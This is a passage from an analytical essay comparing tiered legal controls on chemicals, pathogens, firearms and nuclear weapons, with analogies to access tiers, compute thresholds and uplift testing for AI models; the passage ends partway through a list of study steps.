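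The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Tear gas can therefore be lawful when police use it on rioters and a chemical weapon when an army uses it in battle. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, notes that the definition combines intent with an objective element, the type and quantity of the chemical. Inspectors can't observe intent directly, but they can check this second element, for example by asking why a pesticide plant has a chemical that no pesticide needs.

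The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine which facilities must report to the OPCW and which ones its inspectors visit. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", although people often take them for one. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Guidelines for Schedules of Chemicals* weighs a chemical's danger against its commercial use. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in very large quantities.

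A deadly chemical can be in Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it in bulk to make plastics. Chlorine, the first gas that armies used to kill on a large scale, isn't in any schedule.

The limits for Schedule 1 come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, and those for the other two from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025):

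| Schedule | Amount a site can handle in a year without declaring it | Amount above which inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 100 grams, for research or medical use only | Every declared facility |
| 2 | Up to 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Up to 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The allowance for Schedule 3 is 300,000 times the one for Schedule 1. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and must do most of its production at a single small facility. It may send them only to another member state, normally after 30 days' notice, and the recipient can't pass them on to a third country. Plants that make chemicals outside the schedules must also be declared if they produce enough, and NACWC gives the threshold as 200 tonnes a year for most organic chemicals.

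Quantity limits give people a reason to split their stock into small lots. The UK guidance addresses this by adding up production across a site, so three plants that make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram limit all have to declare it. An AI company that limits requests per account would need a similar rule for customers who open several accounts.

The nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 shows why the treaty needs both a purpose test and lists. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. No schedule listed it, but it was still a chemical weapon because the treaty's purpose test, the general-purpose criterion, covers unlisted chemicals, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. However, no factory had a specific duty to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical. In 2019 the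 member states added three chemical families and one single chemical to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes this as the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect, 22 years earlier.

The Salisbury attackers carried their nerve agent in a fake perfume bottle. Inspectors who check tonnes of chemicals at industrial plants are very unlikely to find such a small amount, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to apply its prohibitions to private individuals through criminal law.

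### When a purpose test reaches too far

In 1998 the United States copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word into section 229 of title 18. The section makes it a crime for any person to have or use a chemical weapon, meaning any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. This broad definition does little harm between governments, because inspectors and diplomats have no interest in petty crime, but it can do more in domestic law, because prosecutors do.

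Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her close friend Myrlinda Haynes pregnant. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, Bond spread two irritating chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. She had stolen one from her employer and bought the other on Amazon. Both could be lethal in large enough doses, but Bond apparently hoped to give Haynes a rash. Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year prison sentence.

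All nine justices of the Supreme Court sided with Bond in *Bond v. United States* in 2014, although they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that section 229 didn't cover her conduct. He wrote that the government's reading would extend the law to kitchen detergent and laundry stain remover, and would turn a statute about war, terrorism and assassination into a federal law against ordinary poisoning. States already prosecute assaults, and he would not assume that Congress meant to take over that work without saying so clearly. Justice Scalia wrote that the text plainly covered Bond's conduct, but that Congress had no constitutional power to apply it to her.

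Scalia read the statute's words more accurately than the majority did in Bond v. United States, which shows how badly the statute was drafted. The majority narrowed it by relying on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and the circumstances of the crime. The result was sensible for Bond, but the ruling gave no clear rule for later cases. A test based on purpose can cover a poison that nobody has listed, but unless it also requires a minimum level of harm, it treats a jealous neighbor like a terrorist.

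An AI law could easily repeat the mistake by putting every harmful use of a powerful model in the most serious class of offence. A student who used the model to write cruel messages to a classmate would then have committed the same class of offence as someone who used it to attack a hospital. A drafter could avoid this by naming the harms that belong in that class, such as mass casualties, and leaving the rest to ordinary criminal law.

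### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacist groups, obtained plague bacteria by mail order from a culture collection. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of dangerous pathogens. In 2001 anthrax sent through the mail killed five people, and the next year Congress extended the rules to possession.

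The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, regulates roughly sixty pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory must register for the particular agents, places and kinds of work involved. It must also have approved safety and security plans and appoint a responsible official, who answers for compliance. Each person who will have access to an agent needs separate approval, which lasts up to three years and requires an FBI check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records. A registered laboratory therefore can't let a new technician handle anthrax until the technician is approved, and even a scientist who passes the FBI check can't keep it outside a registered facility.

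These checks look for people with a bad record, which the chief suspect in the anthrax attacks didn't have. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. Still, the case made the government take the threat from insiders more seriously. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, and in 2012 regulators put anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and several others into a new class called Tier 1.

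Tier 1 agents require extra physical barriers and a fast security response to break-ins. Before anyone gets access to one, the laboratory must also assess whether that person is suitable, even if the FBI check found nothing. It must then monitor them for as long as they have access and give colleagues a way to report worrying behavior. Companies that run verification programmes for biologists have the same insider problem, since a real researcher at a real institute would pass almost any initial check.

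Controls on pathogens and toxins depend much less on quantity than controls on chemicals do. Each lead researcher can hold a small amount of some toxins without being regulated, because toxins don't reproduce. Live viruses and bacteria have no similar exemption, since a laboratory can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. Open-weight models are similar to live agents because anyone who has one copy can make more.

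The program controls some activities as well as materials. A registered laboratory needs specific permission for certain experiments, such as those that would make an agent resistant to the drugs doctors use against it. This is a useful model for AI companies, which could approve a customer for most biology work but review a few kinds of project one at a time. The program's main weakness is that it works from a list of names. A newly engineered pathogen that isn't on the list may need no registration, which leaves only criminal laws that depend on a person's purpose.

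### Bans on private weapons of mass destruction

American law comes close to banning anyone from owning a weapon of mass destruction, but some of the statutes ban an object while others ban a purpose or a use.

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime for anyone to make, acquire or possess an atomic weapon outside the government's authorized program, whatever their reason, even if they only want to display it in a museum. The act regulates nuclear materials in tiers. A company needs a specific licence for enriched uranium or plutonium, while a hobbyist can keep a small amount of natural uranium ore without applying for one. The act also restricts information about weapon design regardless of the intent of the person sharing it, which makes it far stricter than the rule on teaching people to make bombs.

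Section 175c of title 18 forbids anyone to possess the smallpox virus without authority from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Other pathogens come under section 175, which has two offences that depend on the purpose of possession. Possessing any biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence. Possessing a type or quantity that isn't reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose can bring up to ten years, even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to hurt anyone. Congress added this lesser offence in 2001, and it is useful because intent is hard to prove before an attack. Section 229 applies the purpose test to chemicals, within whatever limits *Bond* now sets.

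Section 2332a is the statute that uses the phrase "weapon of mass destruction", and it differs from the others because it doesn't ban possession. It punishes people who use such a weapon without lawful authority, or who threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. Prosecutors used it against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who helped bomb the Boston Marathon in 2013 with explosives packed into pressure cookers. Its definition covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and any destructive device, including an ordinary hand grenade. A civilian who registers a grenade and pays the $200 tax therefore lawfully owns something that federal law calls a weapon of mass destruction. The label is a poor guide to a weapon's tier, and an AI law that relied on a phrase such as "catastrophic capability" would need a much tighter definition.

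A ban on the weapon itself works for atomic weapons because inspectors can recognise one and no private person has a good use for it. Neither is true of most chemicals and germs, so lawmakers also consider the purpose for which someone holds them. But licensing regimes, which decide in advance who may have a material, rarely rely on purpose alone. They start with a list of materials, vet the holder or set a threshold quantity, and use the declared purpose as a further check. Purpose is the only test mainly in criminal law, where a court can examine what a person did.

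| Regime | Item | Holder | Purpose | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Firearms Act | Mechanical features, bore and barrel length | Vetted person on a federal register | Little role | Separate approval for each weapon |
| US explosives law | Explosive materials, with exemptions | Licence or permit holder, plus employees with access | Seller records the intended use | Six deliveries on a limited permit; 50-pound exemption for black powder |
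| EU precursor rules | Nine restricted and nine reportable substances | Licensed private buyer or professional | Must fit the buyer's need or trade | Concentration limits; sellers report unusual amounts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Listed chemicals | Member states and the facilities they approve | Permitted purposes only | From 100 grams to 200 tonnes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, general-purpose criterion | Any toxic chemical | Every member state | Decisive | Must fit the purpose |
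| Select agent program | Roughly sixty named pathogens and toxins | Registered laboratory and individually approved staff | Work covered by the registration | Small exemptions for toxins only |
| Section 175, biological weapons | Any biological agent or toxin | Anyone | Decisive | An unjustified amount is itself an offence |
| Section 229, chemical weapons | Any toxic chemical | Anyone | Decisive, as narrowed by *Bond* | Must fit the purpose |
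| Section 175c, smallpox | The virus itself | Anyone without federal authority | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Atomic Energy Act, weapons ban | The weapon itself | Anyone outside the government program | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Section 2332a | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and destructive devices | Anyone without lawful authority | Bans use, threats, attempts and conspiracy, not possession | Irrelevant |

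## Reasons for restricting some weapons more than others

Officials can classify a weapon by measuring its barrel or checking a list of pathogens, but these tests don't explain why the tiers should exist. Philosophers, judges and technology writers have offered several justifications. Some of these support a series of increasingly strict conditions, while others support only a ban on the worst weapons. Applying them to five weapons shows how they differ: a hunting rifle, a machine gun, a hand grenade, a tank's main gun and a nuclear bomb.

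### Weighing harm against benefit

In *Gun Control*, published in the journal *Ethics*, the philosopher LaFollette (2000) separates two questions that people tend to merge. One is which guns, if any, private citizens should not have at all. The other is what conditions should apply to the guns they may have. Someone could support allowing nearly every gun under strict conditions, or banning most guns and barely regulating the rest. Stell (2001), in *Gun Control and the Regulation of Fundamental Rights*, criticizes LaFollette's view of the right to bear arms but agrees that the policy choices are more nuanced than being for or against gun control.

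LaFollette's argument has five main steps:

1. Owning a gun is not a fundamental interest. Free speech is part of a good life whatever a person happens to want, while a gun is only a means to other things.
2. People still have a weaker right to do what matters to them, such as sharing a pint with a friend, so the state needs good evidence of harm before it interferes.
3. Guns are "inherently dangerous", because people designed them to cause harm and anyone can predict that they will. Nuclear weapons are too. Cars are not, although they kill many people.
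4. How far the state may go depends on how likely, grave and widespread the harm is, and on how likely and important the benefits are.
5. If the possible harm is grave and widespread enough, moderate evidence can justify a restriction.

Under step 3, most AI models are more like cars than guns because their developers build them for ordinary work. They can still be subject to control, because step 4 applies to any risky object.

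LaFollette would not abolish shotguns or single-shot rifles without strong evidence, because people have legitimate uses for them. He would ban Teflon-coated bullets, which he describes as useful only for piercing police officers' vests. He does not discuss machine guns separately, but his reasoning suggests tight control, since they are very dangerous and few civilians need one except for sport or collecting. A live grenade has even fewer civilian uses. A tank gun is more destructive than a grenade, but the grenade may deserve the stricter rule because one person can carry it hidden into a public place, while a tank gun needs a vehicle, a crew and shells. A private nuclear bomb has no benefit that could offset the possible harm.

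The principle also supports stricter handgun controls than American law imposes. According to figures LaFollette cites, handguns were used in more than 80 percent of American gun homicides, although long guns outnumbered them about three to one. He sees compelling reasons to control handguns extensively or perhaps abolish them, but hesitates because an unpopular ban could be as hard to enforce as Prohibition was.

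LaFollette's account also explains why the law restricts some people more than others. Most people with felony convictions would never shoot anyone, and they have already served their sentences. LaFollette thinks the state may still bar them from having guns because, as a group, they are more likely to cause harm. The ban is based on predicted risk and is not a further punishment, and a regulator would need the same reasoning to vet users of a restricted AI model.

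### A right that outweighs ordinary benefits

Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, objects that a ban can violate rights even if it saves lives. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to murder one person, even to prevent several other killings.
2. Violating people's right of self-defense, when someone will predictably die as a result, is morally comparable to murder.
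3. It is therefore wrong to do that to prevent several killings, and doing it to many people at once is no better.
4. A gun ban would predictably cause the deaths of many people who could otherwise have defended themselves.
5. A gun ban is therefore wrong even if it prevents several times as many killings as it contributes to.

Huemer supports the second premise with a story. A killer enters a bedroom, and the victim reaches for a gun beside the bed. An accomplice grabs the gun and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Most people would judge the accomplice almost as harshly as a murderer, even though he only took the gun. Huemer thinks a government that confiscates guns does something similar. He acknowledges that consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject the first premise.

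Huemer considers only a ban on all private firearms, which is the more important limitation for access tiers. His argument is much weaker against a ban on one class of weapon. Someone who has to give up a machine gun but can keep a pistol can still fight back against an attacker. The owner's remaining complaint is mainly about recreation, which Huemer takes seriously but which is a weaker ground than self-defense. Requiring a licence that nearly every applicant gets interferes even less, although a delay could matter to someone who needs protection urgently.

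Huemer points out that owning a gun harms nobody until someone separately decides to misuse it. The same is true of a nuclear bomb, so this can't be enough to establish a right to own something. But he also accepts that nobody has a right to impose excessive risks on others, even unintentionally. He thinks ordinary gun ownership doesn't impose such risks, partly because firearms accidents killed only about 0.3 people per 100,000 each year. Keeping a nuclear bomb in a garage plainly would, so even a strong defender of gun rights can accept a top tier of weapons that no private person may own.

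Huemer and LaFollette also disagree about the facts. LaFollette cites a correlation of 0.84 between handgun ownership and murder rates across countries, while conceding that culture explains some of it. Huemer replies that areas of the United States with more guns have less crime, and he relies on a 1993 survey that implied 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year. LaFollette makes the strong objection that only about 1 percent of the surveyed households reported a defensive use, so false reports from a small share of the households that had none could account for most of the total. But Huemer is right to question LaFollette's use of a study in which other gun deaths at home outnumbered killings in self-defense by 43 to 1. Suicides made up 37 of the 43, and most people who defend themselves with a gun never fire it.

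Disputes over how often civilians use weapons to stop crimes matter most for handguns. The case for restricting grenades doesn't depend on these disputes, because no survey has suggested that civilians stop large numbers of crimes with grenades.

### How a tiny chance of misuse adds up

LaFollette compares gun policy to drunk driving. One drunk driver may get home without hurting anyone, but a policy of letting everyone drive drunk will certainly kill people, even though nobody can name them in advance. For weapons, the expected number of deaths each year is

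N × p × D

where N is the number of holders, p is each holder's yearly chance of misusing the weapon, and D is the number of deaths per misuse. These invented figures show how the three interact:

| Rule | Holders | Yearly chance of misuse per holder | Deaths per misuse | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, limited weapon | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Open access, mass-casualty weapon | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
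| Vetting cuts the chance a hundredfold | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Vetting, and far fewer holders | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Under open access, the first two rows each have one misuse a year, but the second has 100,000 times as many deaths. Even extremely effective vetting leaves 10,000 expected deaths. To bring that back down to ten, the state must also turn away 999 of every 1,000 would-be holders.

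Setting the same limit on expected deaths for each class of weapon leads almost directly to a graded system. Suppose a society will accept ten expected deaths a year from each class. It can then let a million people have a weapon without vetting if each misuse kills up to ten people. Vetting is enough for weapons that kill up to 1,000, and vetting plus a cap of 1,000 holders is enough for those that kill up to a million. Anything deadlier needs an even smaller group of holders or a ban. The restrictions get stricter as weapons get deadlier, even if people are no more malicious.

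The calculation assumes that every holder is equally likely to misuse the weapon and acts independently, that every misuse kills the same number of people, that nobody steals a weapon, and that people whom the state refuses don't get one elsewhere. It also leaves out benefits, which would change the limits. A cap of 1,000 holders would do little harm if only a few laboratories need the item, but the same cap on hunting rifles would ruin hunting. The ten expected deaths a year in the last row represent a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that a million people die. Anyone who thinks that is worse than ten separate deaths a year would want stricter limits.

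The assumed chances of misuse are probably too optimistic. Huemer estimates that the United States has about one gun death a year for every 2,000 gun owners. That is 500 times the rate in the first row if each misuse killed one person, although it includes suicides and killings with illegal guns. The assumption that vetting reduces misuse a hundredfold is also generous. Huemer reports that over 89 percent of adult murderers in the largest American counties in 1988 had adult criminal records. Even if a background check kept everyone with a record away from weapons, and none of them found another way to kill, murders by adults would fall only about ninefold.

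A regulator also could not easily confirm that stricter vetting had worked. If a million holders went ten years without any misuse, the regulator could be 95 percent confident only that each holder's yearly chance of misuse was below about three in ten million. That limit is still 30 times the rate in the vetted rows. A regulator can count holders but has to guess at their future behavior, which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous tier small.

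In an essay that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner who could attack a school probably couldn't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Apart from any legal limits, few people can obtain the deadliest weapons because they are so hard to make. An AI model that supplied the missing expertise would remove that protection.

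### "Common use" and "dangerous and unusual"

In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a gun law must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation, and rejected weighing the law's benefits against its burden on the right to bear arms. American courts therefore don't decide gun cases by estimating deaths. When a law bans a type of weapon, most of the argument is about how common the weapon is.

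The phrase "in common use" comes from *United States v. Miller* (1939), a case against two men charged with taking an unregistered sawed-off shotgun across a state line. The Court saw no evidence that such a gun helped maintain a militia, and observed that militiamen had historically brought weapons in common use at the time. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which struck down a handgun ban, the Court turned this observation into a general limit. The Second Amendment protects weapons that law-abiding people commonly have for lawful purposes, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), a case about stun guns, the Court added that the right presumptively covers all "bearable arms", including types that didn't exist when the Amendment was written.

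A bolt-action hunting rifle easily qualifies for Second Amendment protection. In *Heller* the Court indicated that legislatures may ban the M-16. *Supreme Court on AR-15 and Magazine Bans* explains that governments cite this passage to defend bans on military-style rifles generally, while challengers read it as covering only automatic ones. A grenade is uncommon and dangerous. A person cannot carry a tank gun in any ordinary sense. The US Army once had a nuclear demolition charge that one soldier could carry on his back, but no civilian has a nuclear bomb for a lawful purpose.

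The Court has never said how many owners make a weapon common. In *Caetano*, Justice Alito treated about 200,000 civilian-owned stun guns as enough evidence of wide ownership. ATF's latest count of machine guns that private citizens can transfer is slightly higher, so the numbers alone don't explain why stun guns get protection and machine guns don't.

A deeper problem is that banning weapons because they are rare is circular. In *Friedman v. City of Highland Park* (2015), Judge Frank Easterbrook upheld a Chicago suburb's ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines. He pointed out that civilians rarely own machine guns because the law forbids most of them, while semi-automatic rifles are common because most places have allowed them. If rarity justifies a ban, then a ban helps to justify itself by keeping the weapon rare. A manufacturer might also win protection for a new weapon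 by selling enough of them before a legislature acts. Similarly, a rule that exempted AI models already in wide use would reward companies for releasing them quickly.

One reply is to count owners in places where the weapon is legal. This works when one suburb bans a rifle, because people elsewhere can still buy it, but it doesn't help with a national freeze like the one on machine guns in 1986. In *United States of America v. Joseph Paul Berger*, a case involving machine guns and silencers, Judge Bibas (2026) wrote that governments may ban weapons that people commonly use principally for crime. This test avoids the circularity if the criminal use came before the ban, as it did with machine guns in the 1920s, but a newly invented weapon has no record of use for a court to examine.

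Another answer does not depend on a weapon's popularity. At the Supreme Court on 2 December 2026, Justice Gorsuch suggested asking whether a weapon is suited to self-defense and militia service. *AR-15 Bans* (Henderson, 2026) reports him saying that a semi-automatic rifle would meet that standard "the day it is put on the market". *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Cavedon, Neily and Greenberg, 2026) similarly argues that the Second Amendment protects arms suited to a reserve militia, and denies that this leads to absurd results. The standard isn't circular, but machine guns are extremely useful to a militia, so its supporters need another reason to exclude them.

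The cases before the Court that day challenge bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. The official question in the Supreme Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), since renamed *Khaya v. Cook County*, is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess these rifles. Elizabeth Prelogar, who defended the bans, proposed that governments may ban "unusually dangerous" weapons. Justice Barrett objected that her reasons would also cover semi-automatic handguns, which *Heller* protects. *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Barrett was just as worried about the challengers' position, which she thought would leave legislatures few ways to respond to mass shootings. Justice Kagan asked whether people who wanted hand grenade launchers should get them too. The government's lawyer, who supported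 the challengers, answered that a weapon must be in common use for lawful purposes to be protected.

In a press account, *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case*, Cruise (2026) counted four justices who leaned toward the challengers and three who seemed likely to uphold the bans, with Barrett doubtful of both sides and Chief Justice Roberts critical of the common-use test. The bans stay in force until the Court rules, which it should do by early July 2027.

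Whatever the outcome, common use can only separate weapons a legislature may ban from those it may not. The middle tier depends on how much regulation short of a ban the Amendment allows. In *Berger*, Bibas upheld the federal registration requirement for silencers as "a minimal, objective hoop". Barrett suggested at the December argument that governments might be able to regulate a popular weapon very heavily, for instance through taxes, even if they couldn't ban it. If a majority adopted that view, AR-15s could face rules like those imposed on machine guns in 1934.

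### The state's monopoly on force

Smith argues that a private firm shouldn't control something as powerful as a nuclear weapon because a state must be able to overcome any private group. Otherwise, it can't make laws, protect the public or carry out its voters' decisions. Some weapons would take that ability away. The American military couldn't stop the owner of one nuclear bomb from destroying a city, even though the bomb couldn't defeat the military. Smith's argument doesn't depend on popularity or on a count of deaths.

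Smith draws on Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and argues that the elected president answers to voters, while Amodei does not. Thompson thinks that if AI becomes comparable to nuclear weapons, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. The policy writer Dean Ball agrees that private firms probably shouldn't set military policy by contract. But he thinks the government should just have canceled Anthropic's contract, and that its threat to cut the company off from other businesses was an attack on private property. His objection to the government's method is compatible with the monopoly principle.

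The principle is usually associated with the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on the *legitimate* use of force. Weber's version allows private weapons, because a state can authorize citizens to have them. Smith needs a stronger claim about physical power, and that claim applies to very few weapons. A hunting rifle, a machine gun, a box of grenades or a single tank gun won't defeat an army, so Smith's tank example illustrates his principle poorly, as well as being wrong about the law. A large private force with ordinary rifles would be a greater threat to the state, but the natural remedy is a law against private armies. Of the five weapons, only the nuclear bomb is clearly powerful enough for Smith's principle to apply.

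Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same concern about power. *OSD 384*, a newsletter from the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, argues that dangerous technology, including AI, should be decentralized on the model of the Second Amendment. The philosopher Samuel Wheeler defends private arms as a way to resist a government that attacks its own people. LaFollette, in *Controlling Guns*, answers that resisting a modern army would take much heavier weapons, and that most people would rather risk oppression than let everyone have them. If resistance is the purpose, grenades and tank guns deserve more protection than hunting rifles, which reverses the usual tiers.

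Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that wide access to AI keeps people safe by creating a balance of power. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe replies that Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and that a stable balance among 8.3 billion people is far from assured. Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. That exception makes sense, because a balance of power needs a defense that works in time. A homeowner's rifle may deter an armed burglar, but owning a virus wouldn't protect him from someone else's.

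### Which reasons support graded tiers

The table applies each argument to the five weapons. The Huemer entries extend his reasoning beyond the total ban he discusses, and the common-use entries give the likely result under current case law.

| Reason | Hunting rifle | Machine gun | Grenade | Tank gun | Nuclear bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm against benefit (LaFollette) | Allow, with modest checks | Vet closely and limit numbers | Vet very closely or ban | Vet closely | Ban |
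| Right of self-defense (Huemer) | A ban needs enormous benefits | Weaker claim, mainly recreation | Little claim | Little claim | No right, because the risk is excessive |
| Common use | Legislature can't ban it | Legislature may ban it | Legislature may ban it | Legislature may ban it | Legislature may ban it |
| Monopoly on force (Smith and Thompson) | No reason to restrict | No reason to restrict | No reason to restrict | No reason to restrict a single one | Ban |

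Only the comparison of harm with benefit supports a middle tier on its own, because it gives the state a reason to add conditions gradually as a weapon becomes deadlier or less useful. Huemer's argument makes it harder to justify banning weapons in the lowest tier, since the state would need to show far more than a small net saving of lives before taking away a gun that people rely on for defense. The monopoly argument supports a firm limit on which weapons people may own. This limit is helpful because the expected-harm calculation alone might allow a thousand carefully vetted people to own nuclear bombs.

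The drawback of relying on harm and benefit is that somebody has to estimate them. Officials have decades of sales and death records for rifles, and researchers still disagree. For a new weapon or AI capability, a regulator would have to estimate deaths per misuse before any misuse had happened.

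## Measuring an AI capability so that a law can refer to it

Regulators can't count deaths from misuse in advance, so they have to base the rules on something they can measure in the AI system itself. The test for a machine gun, "a single function of the trigger", is a good measure because an examiner can apply it on a workbench, a manufacturer can apply it before making the gun, and a defendant can read it in the statute. It is hard to apply to products like bump stocks, but it settles most cases.

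Lawmakers regulating AI have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, while companies rely on tests of what the model can do. Tests measure the danger more directly, but they are much harder to write into a statute.

### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it as

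C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it reads in training. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model that uses 100 billion weights and reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is just under the threshold in the EU AI Act, and training on another two trillion tokens would take the model over it. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer has extra duties to evaluate it, report incidents and protect it from attack. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill SB 315 use the same figure, according to Latham & Watkins'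 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts, and because very large runs need expensive hardware that is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the supply chain for advanced chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies each, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between six and 59 manufacturers. As a legal test,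 compute has most of the virtues of the trigger rule, but its connection to harm is weak.

### Why compute drifts away from capability

Developers keep learning to get more ability from the same amount of computation. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in a little over two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model using fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

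Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of producing a working cyberattack on each try, and the attacker can check whether each try worked. After 300 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An attacker with a larger budget therefore gets a far more dangerous tool from the same weights. Developers can also add abilities through further training that uses little compute compared with the original run. California counts this extra compute, but the count doesn't help much when a small amount of training makes a large difference.

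Measures based on training compute also miss small specialised models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) disputes the belief that security risk grows with the compute used to train large language models. It points out that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. It also cites research in which an AI system built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which were not on any watchlist.

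The Ukrainian example matters less for access tiers, because an army at war will build targeting software regardless of what the public is allowed to have. The drug-discovery example is more troubling, because a civilian laboratory might well own such a system. The Biden order partly addressed this problem with a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, set at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the main one. But its drafters had to think of biology in advance, and the order had no equivalent threshold for chemistry.

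Gupta and Reddie also think compute thresholds are politically fragile. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that used compute to restrict exports of chips and model weights. Within four months it said it would drop the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Nobody had specified which harm the limits were meant to prevent, so officials could relax them without showing that the harm had become less likely.

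This is a good argument for naming the harm, but Gupta and Reddie's definition is far too broad. They would count a system as weaponized if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause physical, digital or psychological harm. Almost any strong coding or writing model would qualify, and a prosecutor could use the definition to repeat the overreach of the *Bond* case.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a different general measure, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. Unlike compute, it improves when developers find better methods. OpenAI would sensibly use it alongside other tests, because a model designed for proteins could predict English badly and still be dangerous.

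De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". That seems right. A regulator can use compute to decide which models to test, as long as it can also test smaller models that raise concern. The EU AI Act already works somewhat like this. A developer whose model is above the Act's compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

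### How an uplift study works

Biological and chemical risks are hard to test because the worrying outcome is a person succeeding at something they couldn't have done alone. Researchers therefore test people as well as models. A typical uplift study has these steps:

1. Choose a safe task that stands in for part of a harmful project, such as a laboratory technique or a written plan.
2. Recruit people with the background of the attackers in question, often novices.
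3. Assign them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI model, usually with its safeguards removed.
4. Have experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who used the model.
5. Compare the groups. The difference is the uplift.

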